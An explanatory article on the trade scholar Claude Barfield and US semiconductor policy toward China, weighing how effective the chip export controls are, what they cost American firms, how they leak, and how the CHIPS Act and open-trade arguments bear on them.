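# Claude Barfield on Semiconductor Export Controls, Chip Subsidies and Trade with China

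## Who is Claude Barfield, and which chip policies does he write about?

Claude Barfield is an American scholar of trade and technology policy at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets. He has written on trade agreements, the World Trade Organization (WTO), intellectual property and economic rivalry with China. He has also commented on US export controls and subsidies for computer chips. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to restrict China's access to advanced chips. These controls forbid the sale of specified goods, software or know-how to a country, firm or use, or require a licence for it. The United States has also tried to rebuild its own chipmaking through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (the CHIPS Act), which subsidises domestic chip manufacturing and research.

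In a short essay, *The Intel Challenge and Trump’s Foolhardy Plans for Semiconductor Tariffs*, Barfield (2025) urged the government to sign contracts with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and others if the American firm Intel kept struggling to make chips. He also opposed tariffs on imported chips and remarked in a parenthesis that export controls will not hold China back forever.

### Career

Barfield took a bachelor's degree at Johns Hopkins University and a master's and a doctorate at Northwestern. He started out as an academic, on the faculty at Yale from 1962 to 1969 and at the University of Munich in 1968–69, according to a career list from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). He was also on the faculty at Wabash College in Indiana, according to a profile from the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank.

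He then left teaching to report for *National Journal*, a magazine about federal policy, from 1970 to 1974. He spent the next three years as deputy assistant secretary for research at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and worked on the staff of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee from 1977 to 1979. From 1979 to 1981 he was co-staff director of the President's Commission for a National Agenda for the Eighties, which Jimmy Carter set up to propose priorities for the decade.

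Between 1982 and 1985, Barfield was a consultant to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates trade agreements for the president. American and Japanese chipmakers were quarrelling in those years over chip prices and foreign firms' access to the Japanese market, and in 1986 the two governments signed the Semiconductor Agreement, which covered both issues.

He later joined AEI. When he testified about the WTO to a Senate subcommittee in July 2005, he gave his title as resident scholar and director of science and technology policy studies (Barfield, 2005, *Testimony of Dr. Claude Barfield*). The Korea Economic Institute also lists him as a resident scholar, with cybersecurity and digital privacy among his fields. He was still writing for AEI in February 2025, when the essay on Intel appeared.

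### Why a trade scholar writes about chips and AI

Countries have fought over trade in chips for decades, and Barfield came to the subject through those disputes. A library catalogue lists his book *High-Tech Protectionism* under anti-dumping laws, steel, supercomputers and semiconductors. An anti-dumping duty is a tariff on imports that a government judges to be sold below cost or below their price in the exporter's home market. Barfield also wrote a study of the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei and its investment in the United States. Huawei later became one of the first Chinese firms to face American export restrictions.

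Barfield came to write about artificial intelligence (AI) through his work on digital trade rules. In 2024 Katherine Tai, then US Trade Representative, argued that the US should hold back from international rules on data because it needed a new AI policy. In *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, Barfield (2024) responded by citing the text of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). The agreement commits its members to let data flow across borders, bars them from requiring firms to store data locally, and protects algorithms. Barfield argued that the USMCA's exception for legitimate public policy leaves governments full authority to regulate AI. He added that nobody in Congress or among America's trading partners had raised an alarm about the agreement's wording.

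"Full authority" is a generous reading. Under the USMCA's article on data flows, a government that invokes the exception may restrict transfers only as far as its objective requires, so a trade panel could still find an AI rule too broad. The argument from silence is even weaker, since most countries had barely begun to write AI laws. But the post does show why a trade specialist would write about AI, which governments regulate partly by controlling what crosses their borders. Barfield was writing about data in 2024, and by February 2025 he was writing about the chips that companies use to train AI models.

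### Who makes the chips

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act* defines a chip as a set of electronic circuits on a small flat piece of silicon. Silicon is a semiconductor, a material that can either conduct electricity or block it. Pure silicon barely conducts at room temperature, so manufacturers add small amounts of boron or phosphorus to make it conduct better. They place these impurities precisely to build transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A modern AI processor has tens of billions of transistors.

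Designing such a chip and manufacturing it are now largely separate businesses. Nvidia and AMD, the best-known American designers of AI processors, own no chip factories, known as fabs. They send their designs to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC. Intel is unusual among American firms because it both designs advanced processors and runs its own fabs.

The United States is therefore strong in chip design but much weaker in manufacturing. In *Does America Need an Industrial Policy for Semiconductors?*, a 2023 Mercatus Center conversation, David Masci said that much of the world's high-end design is done in the United States, but that the country makes only about 12 percent of the world's chips. That figure covers chips of every grade, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines.

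Production of the most advanced chips is far more concentrated. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* puts TSMC's share of chips below seven nanometres at 80 to 90 percent. American Compass is an advocacy group, but it took the number from TrendForce, a market research firm. "Seven nanometres" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology; smaller numbers mean newer generations that fit more transistors in the same space. Most of TSMC's advanced output comes from Taiwan, with a growing amount from Arizona. Barfield's own figure is 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, which is the top of that range.

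TSMC in turn depends on machines that it cannot build. To make a chip, a fab coats a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive layer, projects a circuit pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the surface, and repeats the process dozens of times with different patterns and materials. The projection step, called lithography, largely determines how small the chip's features can be. Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength, and manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet light for the most advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines that use it. American Compass notes that the United States and a few allies together control production of the chipmaking equipment that advanced fabs need.

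This concentration affects AI developers more than most buyers. To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of data through it and adjusts billions of numerical settings after each batch. The work is mostly multiplication that can run in parallel, so developers spread it over thousands of processors. Those processors also need a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Three companies make it: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. An Nvidia processor may combine an American design, Taiwanese manufacturing, Korean memory and Dutch lithography, and a buyer who loses access to any one of these has few alternatives.

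Such a short list of suppliers gives the United States leverage, because it and its allies can refuse to sell. It also leaves the United States exposed, since a war, a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan would cut off chips that American companies cannot get elsewhere. Governments have long used industrial policy, meaning action such as subsidies or tariffs that favours a chosen industry, to help their own firms lead a market. The economists Bown and Wang (2024) argue that in semiconductors, governments also have to consider disrupted supplies, trading partners who exploit other countries' dependence on them, and the use of chips in arms, surveillance and AI.

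### The export controls

Before 2022, Washington mostly restricted technology sales to China firm by firm. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, recounts how the first Trump administration limited exports to particular companies, notably Huawei. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of a whole class of technology to all of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces the rules, said the new restrictions were meant to protect national security and foreign policy interests.

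Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the approach as a "high fence around a small yard". The government would cut off China's access to advanced technology with military relevance and let other trade continue. By that account, the aim was much narrower than decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment and technology ties between two economies.

*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, breaks the strategy into steps. The administration wanted to impair Chinese work on AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips. China could then make such chips itself, so the administration also blocked access to advanced Western design software and chipmaking equipment. Since China could then try to build the equipment, the controls also covered Western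 components for it.

To put this into law, the Commerce Department defined advanced chips in 2022 by two thresholds, and a chip that reached both needed a licence. The first was for computing power, which the department calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. It set this threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. The second was for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second, which the A100 also reached. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but needed no licence because its data rate was 400 gigabytes per second.

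The department closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-rate test, which brought the A800 under the controls. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Meanwhile, American diplomats persuaded allies to adopt similar controls, most importantly the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to most of the world. These chips are processors powerful enough for training or running large AI models to fall under US export controls. The rule sorted countries into three groups. A few close allies could buy almost freely, countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained largely shut out, and all others faced limits on quantity. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration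 May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage for deals with individual countries. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on sales to China itself. In March 2025 it blacklisted dozens of Chinese entities. In April it halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but about three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher describes in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In December 2025 it relaxed the rules for a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security then began to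 approve licences for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says exporters now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

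### The CHIPS Act

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on 9 August 2022. CSIS's *Sourcing Requirements and U.S. Technological Competitiveness* summarises the Act's stated purpose as boosting American competitiveness and innovation in semiconductor research and manufacturing. The Act's funding is usually given as $52.7 billion. Of that, $39 billion is for manufacturing, chiefly grants to companies that build, expand or modernise chip factories in the United States. Another $11 billion is for research and development, and the rest is for defence, international and workforce programmes. CSIS counts tax credits within the $52.7 billion, but the Act's 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories is additional.

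A company applies to the Commerce Department for a grant and negotiates a contract, and the department pays the money as the project reaches agreed milestones. The grants carry conditions about China, known as guardrails. For ten years, a recipient may not substantially expand its capacity to make advanced chips in China or certain other countries, with exceptions for older types of chip. The government can reclaim the grant from a company that breaks the agreement.

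## Why does Barfield favour open trade, and what does he make of China?

The chip controls and the CHIPS Act came during a wider American retreat from open trade, most of which Barfield has criticised. In *The Twilight of US Trade Leadership*, Barfield (2024) blamed both Donald Trump and Joe Biden for the retreat. By his account, the United States had led a worldwide system of trade rules since the Second World War and began to abandon it in 2017. He thinks this has hurt the American economy and helped China.

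### What the United States gave up

Barfield singles out two of Trump's decisions. In 2017 Trump withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement the Obama administration negotiated with eleven other Pacific countries, including Japan, Australia and Vietnam but not China. In 2018 he put tariffs on foreign steel and aluminium, even from allies, on national security grounds that Barfield calls spurious.

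Barfield writes that Biden took a friendlier tone with allies but continued many of Trump's worst policies. Biden kept many of the metal tariffs and did not revive the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against the rulings of dispute panels. The Trump administration had blocked new appointments to it until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A country that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, as the United States did when panels ruled against its metal tariffs.

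Biden's main trade initiative in Asia was the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. He launched it in Tokyo in May 2022 with thirteen other countries, as an executive agreement that would bypass Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US Indo-Pacific Economic Framework*. The United States asked its partners for concessions on labour rights and the environment but would not offer them better access to American buyers in return. Barfield blames that refusal for the deadlock in the trade talks, which failed in November 2023. He calls the failure an "embarrassing debacle" that confirmed Asian doubts about America's reliability.

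Barfield thinks Biden's most damaging reversal was on digital trade, because the digital economy is becoming more central. American negotiators at the WTO had long pressed for digital rules much like those in the USMCA, but in October 2023 Katherine Tai withdrew American support for those proposals. Barfield notes that even Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, called the withdrawal a "win" for China. The Stimson Center's *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn’t* adds that the administration also paused talks on the Indo-Pacific framework's digital chapter.

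Barfield thinks leaving the TPP hurt the United States strategically as well as economically, because other countries went ahead with trade agreements without it. The remaining TPP members signed a successor agreement, the CPTPP, in 2018. In 2020, fifteen Asian and Pacific countries, including China, signed the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership. China has also applied to join the CPTPP, and Barfield thinks it may eventually get in. China would then help run the successor to an agreement that Obama had promoted as a way to write Asia's trade rules before China did.

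The economic half of this claim is weaker. In 2016 the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, estimated that the TPP would raise American GDP by about 0.15 percent by 2032, and losing that much hardly amounts to a twilight. Barfield points out that other countries notified 36 trade agreements to the WTO while Biden's framework stalled, but the number of agreements is a poor measure of how much trade they created. His case therefore depends mostly on the strategic loss, which is much harder to measure.

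### From gains from trade to pressure on China

Barfield's argument starts from the ordinary gains from trade. In 2011 he and Philip Levy published *Swap: How Trade Works*, which Policy Forum's *Claude Barfield* describes as a concise introduction to the principles of world economics. The best known of those principles is comparative advantage, the idea that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

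Suppose 100 American workers can produce either 10 chip designs or 10 batches of finished chips in a year, while 100 Taiwanese workers can produce either 4 designs or 8 batches. The Americans are better at both. If 100 Americans move from manufacturing to design, and 150 Taiwanese move from design to manufacturing, America makes 10 more designs and 10 fewer batches, while Taiwan makes 6 fewer designs and 12 more batches. Together they make 4 more designs and 2 more batches, and trade lets them share the surplus.

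The 100 Americans who left the factory may never find work designing chips. Wallach (2022), in *Lori Wallach Testimony*, told a commission that advises Congress on China that three decades of free-trade policy had hollowed out American manufacturing, eliminated millions of well-paid jobs and left the country with fragile supply chains. The theory of comparative advantage allows for such losses because it concerns a country's total income, not who receives it.

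Barfield turns to shared rules because countries also need some assurance that markets will stay open before they specialise. A Taiwanese company that builds a factory for American customers can lose its investment if a tariff shuts it out the following year. The WTO exists partly to prevent that, and Barfield wrote a book about its future, *Free Trade, Sovereignty, Democracy* (2001). But he also saw faults in it, and RePEc's *Claude Barfield*, an index of economics publications, lists a 2002 article of his titled "WTO dispute settlement system in need of change". He did not welcome every trade deal either, and in 1998 he wrote about the "deceptive allure" of a free-trade agreement between the United States and Europe.

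He was cautious about the TPP too. *Is the TPP a Model for Future Trade Agreements?* (2011) quotes a paper in which he considered whether it could be a model for the new century. Older trade agreements dealt mainly with tariffs, but Barfield noted that the TPP's negotiators had also taken up government procurement, telecommunications, investment, intellectual property and supply chains. After the twelve governments concluded the deal, he remarked on the "good deal of hype" around it in an article excerpted by The Cipher Brief's *Claude Barfield*. Still, by 2024 he was describing the American withdrawal as a strategic mistake.

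The TPP's chapter on electronic commerce led to the USMCA's stronger digital rules, which Barfield wants future American negotiators to build on. In *US Digital Trade Policy Is in Limbo. . . and That’s Not Good*, Barfield (2024) reported on a debate about these rules. Jonathan McHale, of a technology trade association, argued that barriers to data hurt small companies most, because large ones can afford to get around them. Wallach objected that the USMCA never lets governments limit data flows, though the agreement does have a public-policy exception. Simon Lester, a trade lawyer, asked how wide such an exception should be, since a government may find it much easier to show that a measure is "related" to a public goal than that it is "necessary". Barfield accepted Lester's caution, but he would still start from the USMCA's strict wording and adjust it as needed.

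These rules matter more to Barfield because he thinks China offers an alternative, an "authoritarian state-capitalist model" of heavy subsidies, protection for domestic technology and economic coercion. In *Huawei’s 5G Resilience*, Barfield (2024) wrote that Beijing pays Huawei to install 5G equipment across China, which gives the company some 60 percent of the rollout in the world's second-largest economy, and that it subsidises Huawei's exports as well. As for coercion, China put steep duties on Australian barley and wine in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19.

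Agreements among allies could put pressure on China. They give other Asian countries an alternative to the Chinese market, which makes Chinese threats less frightening, and they give China a reason to change if it wants to join. The TPP, for instance, limited the help governments could give to state-owned companies. Barfield leaves most of this reasoning implicit. Chatham House's *Trump’s tariff policy undermines his own agenda* (2025) applies a similar argument to chips. It argues that the controls on China needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and that allies will be less willing to bear such burdens for a country that threatens them with tariffs.

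China joined the rules-based WTO in 2001 and went on subsidising its industries. ITIF's *Toward Globalization 2.0* (2025) calls the old globalisation a failure but also rejects protectionism, and argues for a trade policy designed to keep China from dominating advanced industries. Barfield presumably shares that aim, but he does not explain why China would keep promises to the CPTPP any better than it kept its promises to the WTO.

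### The Huawei study

Huawei was already a hard case for Barfield's support of open markets in 2011, when he published his study of the company, *Telecoms and the Huawei conundrum*. It was then the world's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment and operated in 140 countries. Barfield noted that it supplied 45 of the world's 50 largest telecom operators. But in the United States it repeatedly met political resistance.

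In 2010 the Obama administration and members of Congress pressed the mobile operator Sprint to exclude Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE, from its network, and CNAS (2019) reports that Sprint agreed. Huawei also tried to acquire the technology of 3Leaf, a small American server company. It did not notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. The committee objected, and Huawei dropped the deal in February 2011. The Cato Institute's *Despite Huawei’s Experience, America Open to Chinese Investment* defended openness to foreign investors, but conceded that Huawei's failure to notify the committee made it look as though the company had structured the deal to escape scrutiny.

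Huawei responded with an open letter asking for a formal investigation, and the House Intelligence Committee carried one out. According to The Diplomat's *The Huawei Dilemma* (2019), the committee feared that a supplier could hide malicious hardware or software in its equipment. The committee also feared that if the supplier managed the customer's network, its staff would have authorised access for years, and Chinese intelligence could recruit some of them. The committee published its report in October 2012, almost a year after Barfield's study, and urged American operators to buy from other companies.

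AEI held an event on the subject in March 2012. The invitation, which VOA Chinese (2012) carried, said the Obama administration seemed to contradict itself by courting Chinese investors while turning Huawei away. It said Barfield's study examined the trade-offs between foreign investment and cybersecurity. Policy Forum also summarises the study but does not give the remedy he proposed.

Inspection was one remedy being tried at the time. In 2010 Britain had opened a centre where specialists examined Huawei's products so that operators could keep buying them. Inspectors may find a flaw in the version they test, but they cannot vouch for every later software update or every technician with access to the network. In 2020 Britain gave up on this compromise and told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

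When Barfield wrote about Huawei again in April 2024, he did not mention his earlier study or say that he had changed his mind. He questioned the Biden administration's preferred remedy, Open RAN, on which it had about $2 billion to spend. Mobile operators usually buy the equipment that connects phones to their network as a package from one company, such as Huawei, Ericsson or Nokia. Open RAN is a set of common standards that would let them mix parts from different suppliers. Barfield warned that an operator with many suppliers would not know whom to call in an emergency. He also thought that mixing components could create new security holes, which he found ironic in a policy meant to remove a security risk.

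### How much decoupling would he accept?

Barfield does not seem to oppose all decoupling. In *The Re-Emergence of Huawei?*, Barfield (2024) called the American controls on Huawei "draconian", but he also attributed the company's survival partly to "muddled US policy" and cited analysts who said that Washington had acted slowly and left loopholes. These criticisms suggest that he accepts some restrictions on technology. His protests in *The Twilight of US Trade Leadership* are about tariffs on allies and abandoned agreements. He would probably keep some technology from some Chinese companies and trade more freely with almost everyone else, but he never uses the word "decoupling" in these pieces or says where he would draw the line.

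Carnegie Endowment's *US-China Technological Decoupling* (2022) also argues for a partial approach, warning against doing too much as well as too little. China's technology sector provides American companies with skilled workers and with revenue that pays for research, but it also supports China's military build-up and domestic repression. Cutting every tie would deprive American companies of those workers and that revenue, but without any restrictions, American money and know-how would keep flowing to the Chinese military's suppliers.

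Dependence is a harder problem for Barfield. In the chip example, specialisation left America with fewer factories, which does no harm as long as Taiwan keeps selling. But a hostile government could threaten to stop selling goods that another country needs. The threat is credible if the buyer cannot quickly replace the goods and the seller can manage without the income. China can make such a threat with rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, because it refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, and within weeks Ford had to halt production at a Chicago plant because it lacked magnets.

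Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets the Trump administration's looser approach to selling AI chips to China as, in part, an implicit admission that this sort of pressure works. In *China's Technology Strategy*, Barfield's AEI colleagues Blumenthal and Scissors (2024) argue that China's fast growth is over and that its leaders have adopted new objectives, described in the article's subtitle as "leverage before growth". If they are right, the usual defence of trade is somewhat weaker, because it assumes that both sides mainly want to be richer. A government that wants leverage may accept a loss to inflict a larger one.

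Dependence on China also makes a sudden break dangerous. In *It's Time for Avalanche Decoupling*, Freymann and Bromley (2025) want the United States to decouple from China in some essential goods but concede that the country relies on China too heavily to do so all at once.

Barfield does not answer the objection in his 2024 essays, but other free-traders have tried to. The Daily Economy's *But What About China?* argues that American tariffs and threats drive other countries towards Beijing, and cites China's record $1.2 trillion trade surplus in 2025 as proof. The surplus is weak evidence for this, since subsidised factories and low household spending in China also increase it.

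A better reply, consistent with Barfield's views, is that the United States should buy more from allies, which an agreement like the TPP would encourage. This could work for clothing or electronics, which Vietnam and Mexico already make in large quantities, but it would help less with rare earths. Few companies will build a refinery just because tariffs are lower, when subsidised Chinese competitors can undercut them as soon as it opens. The US Defense Department dealt with that risk in July 2025 by guaranteeing the American producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years.

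## What does Barfield say about export controls, and does the evidence bear him out?

Barfield's only known statement on the chip controls as a whole is a bracketed remark in his February 2025 essay on Intel that "export controls will not hold China back forever". He made it after mentioning President Trump's commitment to bringing strategic manufacturing back to the United States, and then turned to what Intel should do with its factories.

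He offered no evidence for the remark and did not say how long the controls might work, or whether Washington should tighten, loosen or abandon them. In context, the remark reads as a reason to make chips at home, since the United States cannot rely on withholding advanced chips if China will eventually have them anyway. Someone could accept that reasoning and still support every control now in force.

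Barfield's other work adds little. His 2024 criticism of the "draconian" controls on Huawei concerned one company. In February 2024 he listed Trump's and Biden's trade mistakes but left out the chip controls, which were then sixteen months old. He may have approved of the controls or considered them a security matter. He also discussed chips with the historian Chris Miller on the AEI podcast *Why computer chips have major geopolitical and national-security implications* (2022), but that was seven months before the October 2022 controls.

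Other critics of the controls, including ITIF and Charles Wessner of CSIS, often also argue that the controls reduce American companies' sales, and so their research money, and that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Barfield makes neither argument in these pieces, though both would suit a free-trader.

### How far behind is China?

The word "forever" makes the claim easy to satisfy. Four years of controls are too few to settle it, but they can show how much trouble China has had so far.

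In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines, because the Dutch government had never let ASML sell one to China. It used older machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. Such a machine cannot print the finest patterns in one pass, so the fab splits a pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. Each extra pass takes machine time and must line up with the last to within a few nanometres, so more passes mean more faulty chips.

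The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for its most advanced products, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the paper put the yield on Huawei's best AI processor at close to 40 percent, double the earlier figure. Huawei was aiming for 60 percent.

Suppose a silicon disc costs $10,000 to process and has room for 60 large processors. At a 60 percent yield, the factory gets 36 good ones at $278 each. At 20 percent, it gets 12 at $833 each. Nvidia sells its processors for tens of thousands of dollars, so a Chinese buyer could absorb the higher cost. The loss of 24 processors per disc matters more, because factory capacity is scarce and China cannot simply buy more of the best machines.

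Huawei's output is therefore small. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, compares Huawei with Nvidia in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. In a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, he estimated that Huawei's chips would supply about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He expects Huawei to make more chips each year, but Nvidia's output and the power of its chips to grow faster. McGuire has a stake in the policy's success, and other Chinese companies make AI chips too. But even if the true figures were three times his estimates, the gap would be very large.

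These figures fit an early forecast quite well. The interviewee in The Diplomat's *Chip War* (2022), published two months after the controls began, expected them to be only partly effective at keeping advanced processors out of China but fairly effective at slowing China's progress towards making its own.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers, which suggests how the delay might end. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. China would then need a commercial machine that ran reliably in a factory. If China manages this, Barfield's remark will have come true some ten or fifteen years after the controls began.

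China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best public American ones, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

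Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones, despite having few chips, by stockpiling, renting and smuggling American processors and by finding ways to train with less computing power. They can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, so following takes fewer resources than leading. The shortage may hurt them more after training, since a company needs more processors as it serves more users. But a critic can fairly reply that the controls were mainly meant to slow Chinese AI, and that a lag of several months is a modest result. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the controls.

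### What is a delay worth?

Defenders mostly accept that the controls will not last forever. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that well-targeted controls "need not be perfect to be powerful".

Suppose China would have matched American chip supplies in 2028 without controls, and does so in 2033 with them. Barfield would be right, and the United States would still have had five extra years with more computing power than China. Its companies could use that power to train better models, and use the models to speed up research. Some of the benefits would outlast the lead. If American companies get a model that is good at finding security flaws, and Chinese hackers get one several months later, the companies can repair their software in the meantime.

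The value of such a delay depends on when the most important advances in AI arrive. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025), from the law-and-economics centre ICLE, asks whether policymakers should expect transformative AI within two or three years or only after a decade or more. If it comes soon, the controls will limit China's access to computing power when it matters most. If it comes late, China may have built its own supply chain by then, and the United States will have given up sales and influence for a lead that ended too early. AI has improved very fast since the paper appeared in March 2025, which strengthens the case for a delay.

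The United States also has to use the time that controls provide. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published in April 2026, argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. CSIS supports keeping the most advanced chip technology from China but says that controls cannot replace investment in research and production at home. Barfield's parenthesis is probably best read the same way, since it appears in an essay about rebuilding American chipmaking.

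### Smuggling, rented chips and reluctant allies

Leaks in the export controls shorten the delay they impose on China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hidden. In June 2025, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Smuggling may therefore have been nearly as important a source of AI chips for China as Huawei.

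The technology analyst Gregory Allen reported in March 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to get the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to manufacture more than two million silicon dies for its AI processors. Each 910C processor contains two dies, so that is enough for up to a million processors. Huawei's output of these processors therefore partly reflects TSMC's manufacturing rather than Chinese self-sufficiency.

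Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which aims to curb smuggling by requiring companies to verify that advanced AI chips remain where they are supposed to be. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and time the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The test cannot give an exact location, but it can show whether a chip is in Texas or Shanghai.

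A Chinese company can use a chip without possessing it. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives, carrying a total of 4.8 million gigabytes of training data. Their employer had rented servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers trained their model there and took the results home.

The November 2026 licensing rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies is meant to stop this, but it is too new for anyone to measure its effect. Enforcement will be difficult because a data centre may not know who is behind a customer and, unlike smuggling, renting through a front company moves no goods across a border and leaves only invoices. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* considers this extension of controls beyond hardware, and lists smuggling and uneven enforcement among allies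 as continuing weaknesses.

Washington depends on those allies most for chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that Japanese, Dutch and other European controls are narrower than the American ones, and CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* says that success depends on the allies that hold the key chokepoints. If an American toolmaker stops selling to a Chinese fab but its Japanese rival does not, the American company loses the sale and the fab still gets the machine.

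During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, but in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* compares such leaks with the present controls. The Soviet Union is also a counterexample to Barfield, because it never caught up in chips before it collapsed. But its economy was much smaller and more isolated than China's is, and it had no electronics industry comparable to China's to buy the chips and pay for improvements.

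### What have the controls cost American companies?

Chip companies fund research on the next generation of chips with profits from the current one. If Washington closes a large market, a company earns less, spends less on research, and may lose the lead that the controls were meant to protect. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) makes this case and adds that China is likely to retaliate.

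Nvidia has lost sales in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The company took a $4.5 billion charge after the U.S. government stopped sales of its H20 chip that April. But the Chinese government also contributed to the lost sales. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in September 2025 they told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China.

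The predicted damage to research has not occurred. Nvidia's annual revenue rose from $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to more than $130 billion two years later, and its research spending rose from about $7 billion to $13 billion. Customers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so a chip it could not sell in China mostly went to another buyer. The loss of Chinese customers would matter much more if demand for AI chips slumped.

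Other companies fared worse than Nvidia. In a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to the market, and the companies later lost revenue and cut jobs. The study covers controls on many technologies, so it does not isolate the effect of the October 2022 rules.

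Critics disagree about which controls do the most harm. ITIF objected mainly to the chip controls and thought equipment controls made more sense, because China has fewer alternative suppliers of equipment. In Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that the equipment controls did major collateral damage to American toolmakers. Yet a House committee reported in October 2025 that the five largest toolmakers, three of them American, had sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Chinese fabs were stocking up and expanding their production of older chips. The toolmakers' losses will probably come later, if Chinese fabs replace Western machines with local ones.

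Retaliation has been more serious. In September 2025 Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded in October with sweeping new controls on rare earths. In November both governments suspended their measures for a year, with Washington backing down on its rule to get the rare earths. McGuire may still be right, as he argues on ChinaTalk, that the United States has "escalation dominance", meaning that it could win by raising the stakes further.

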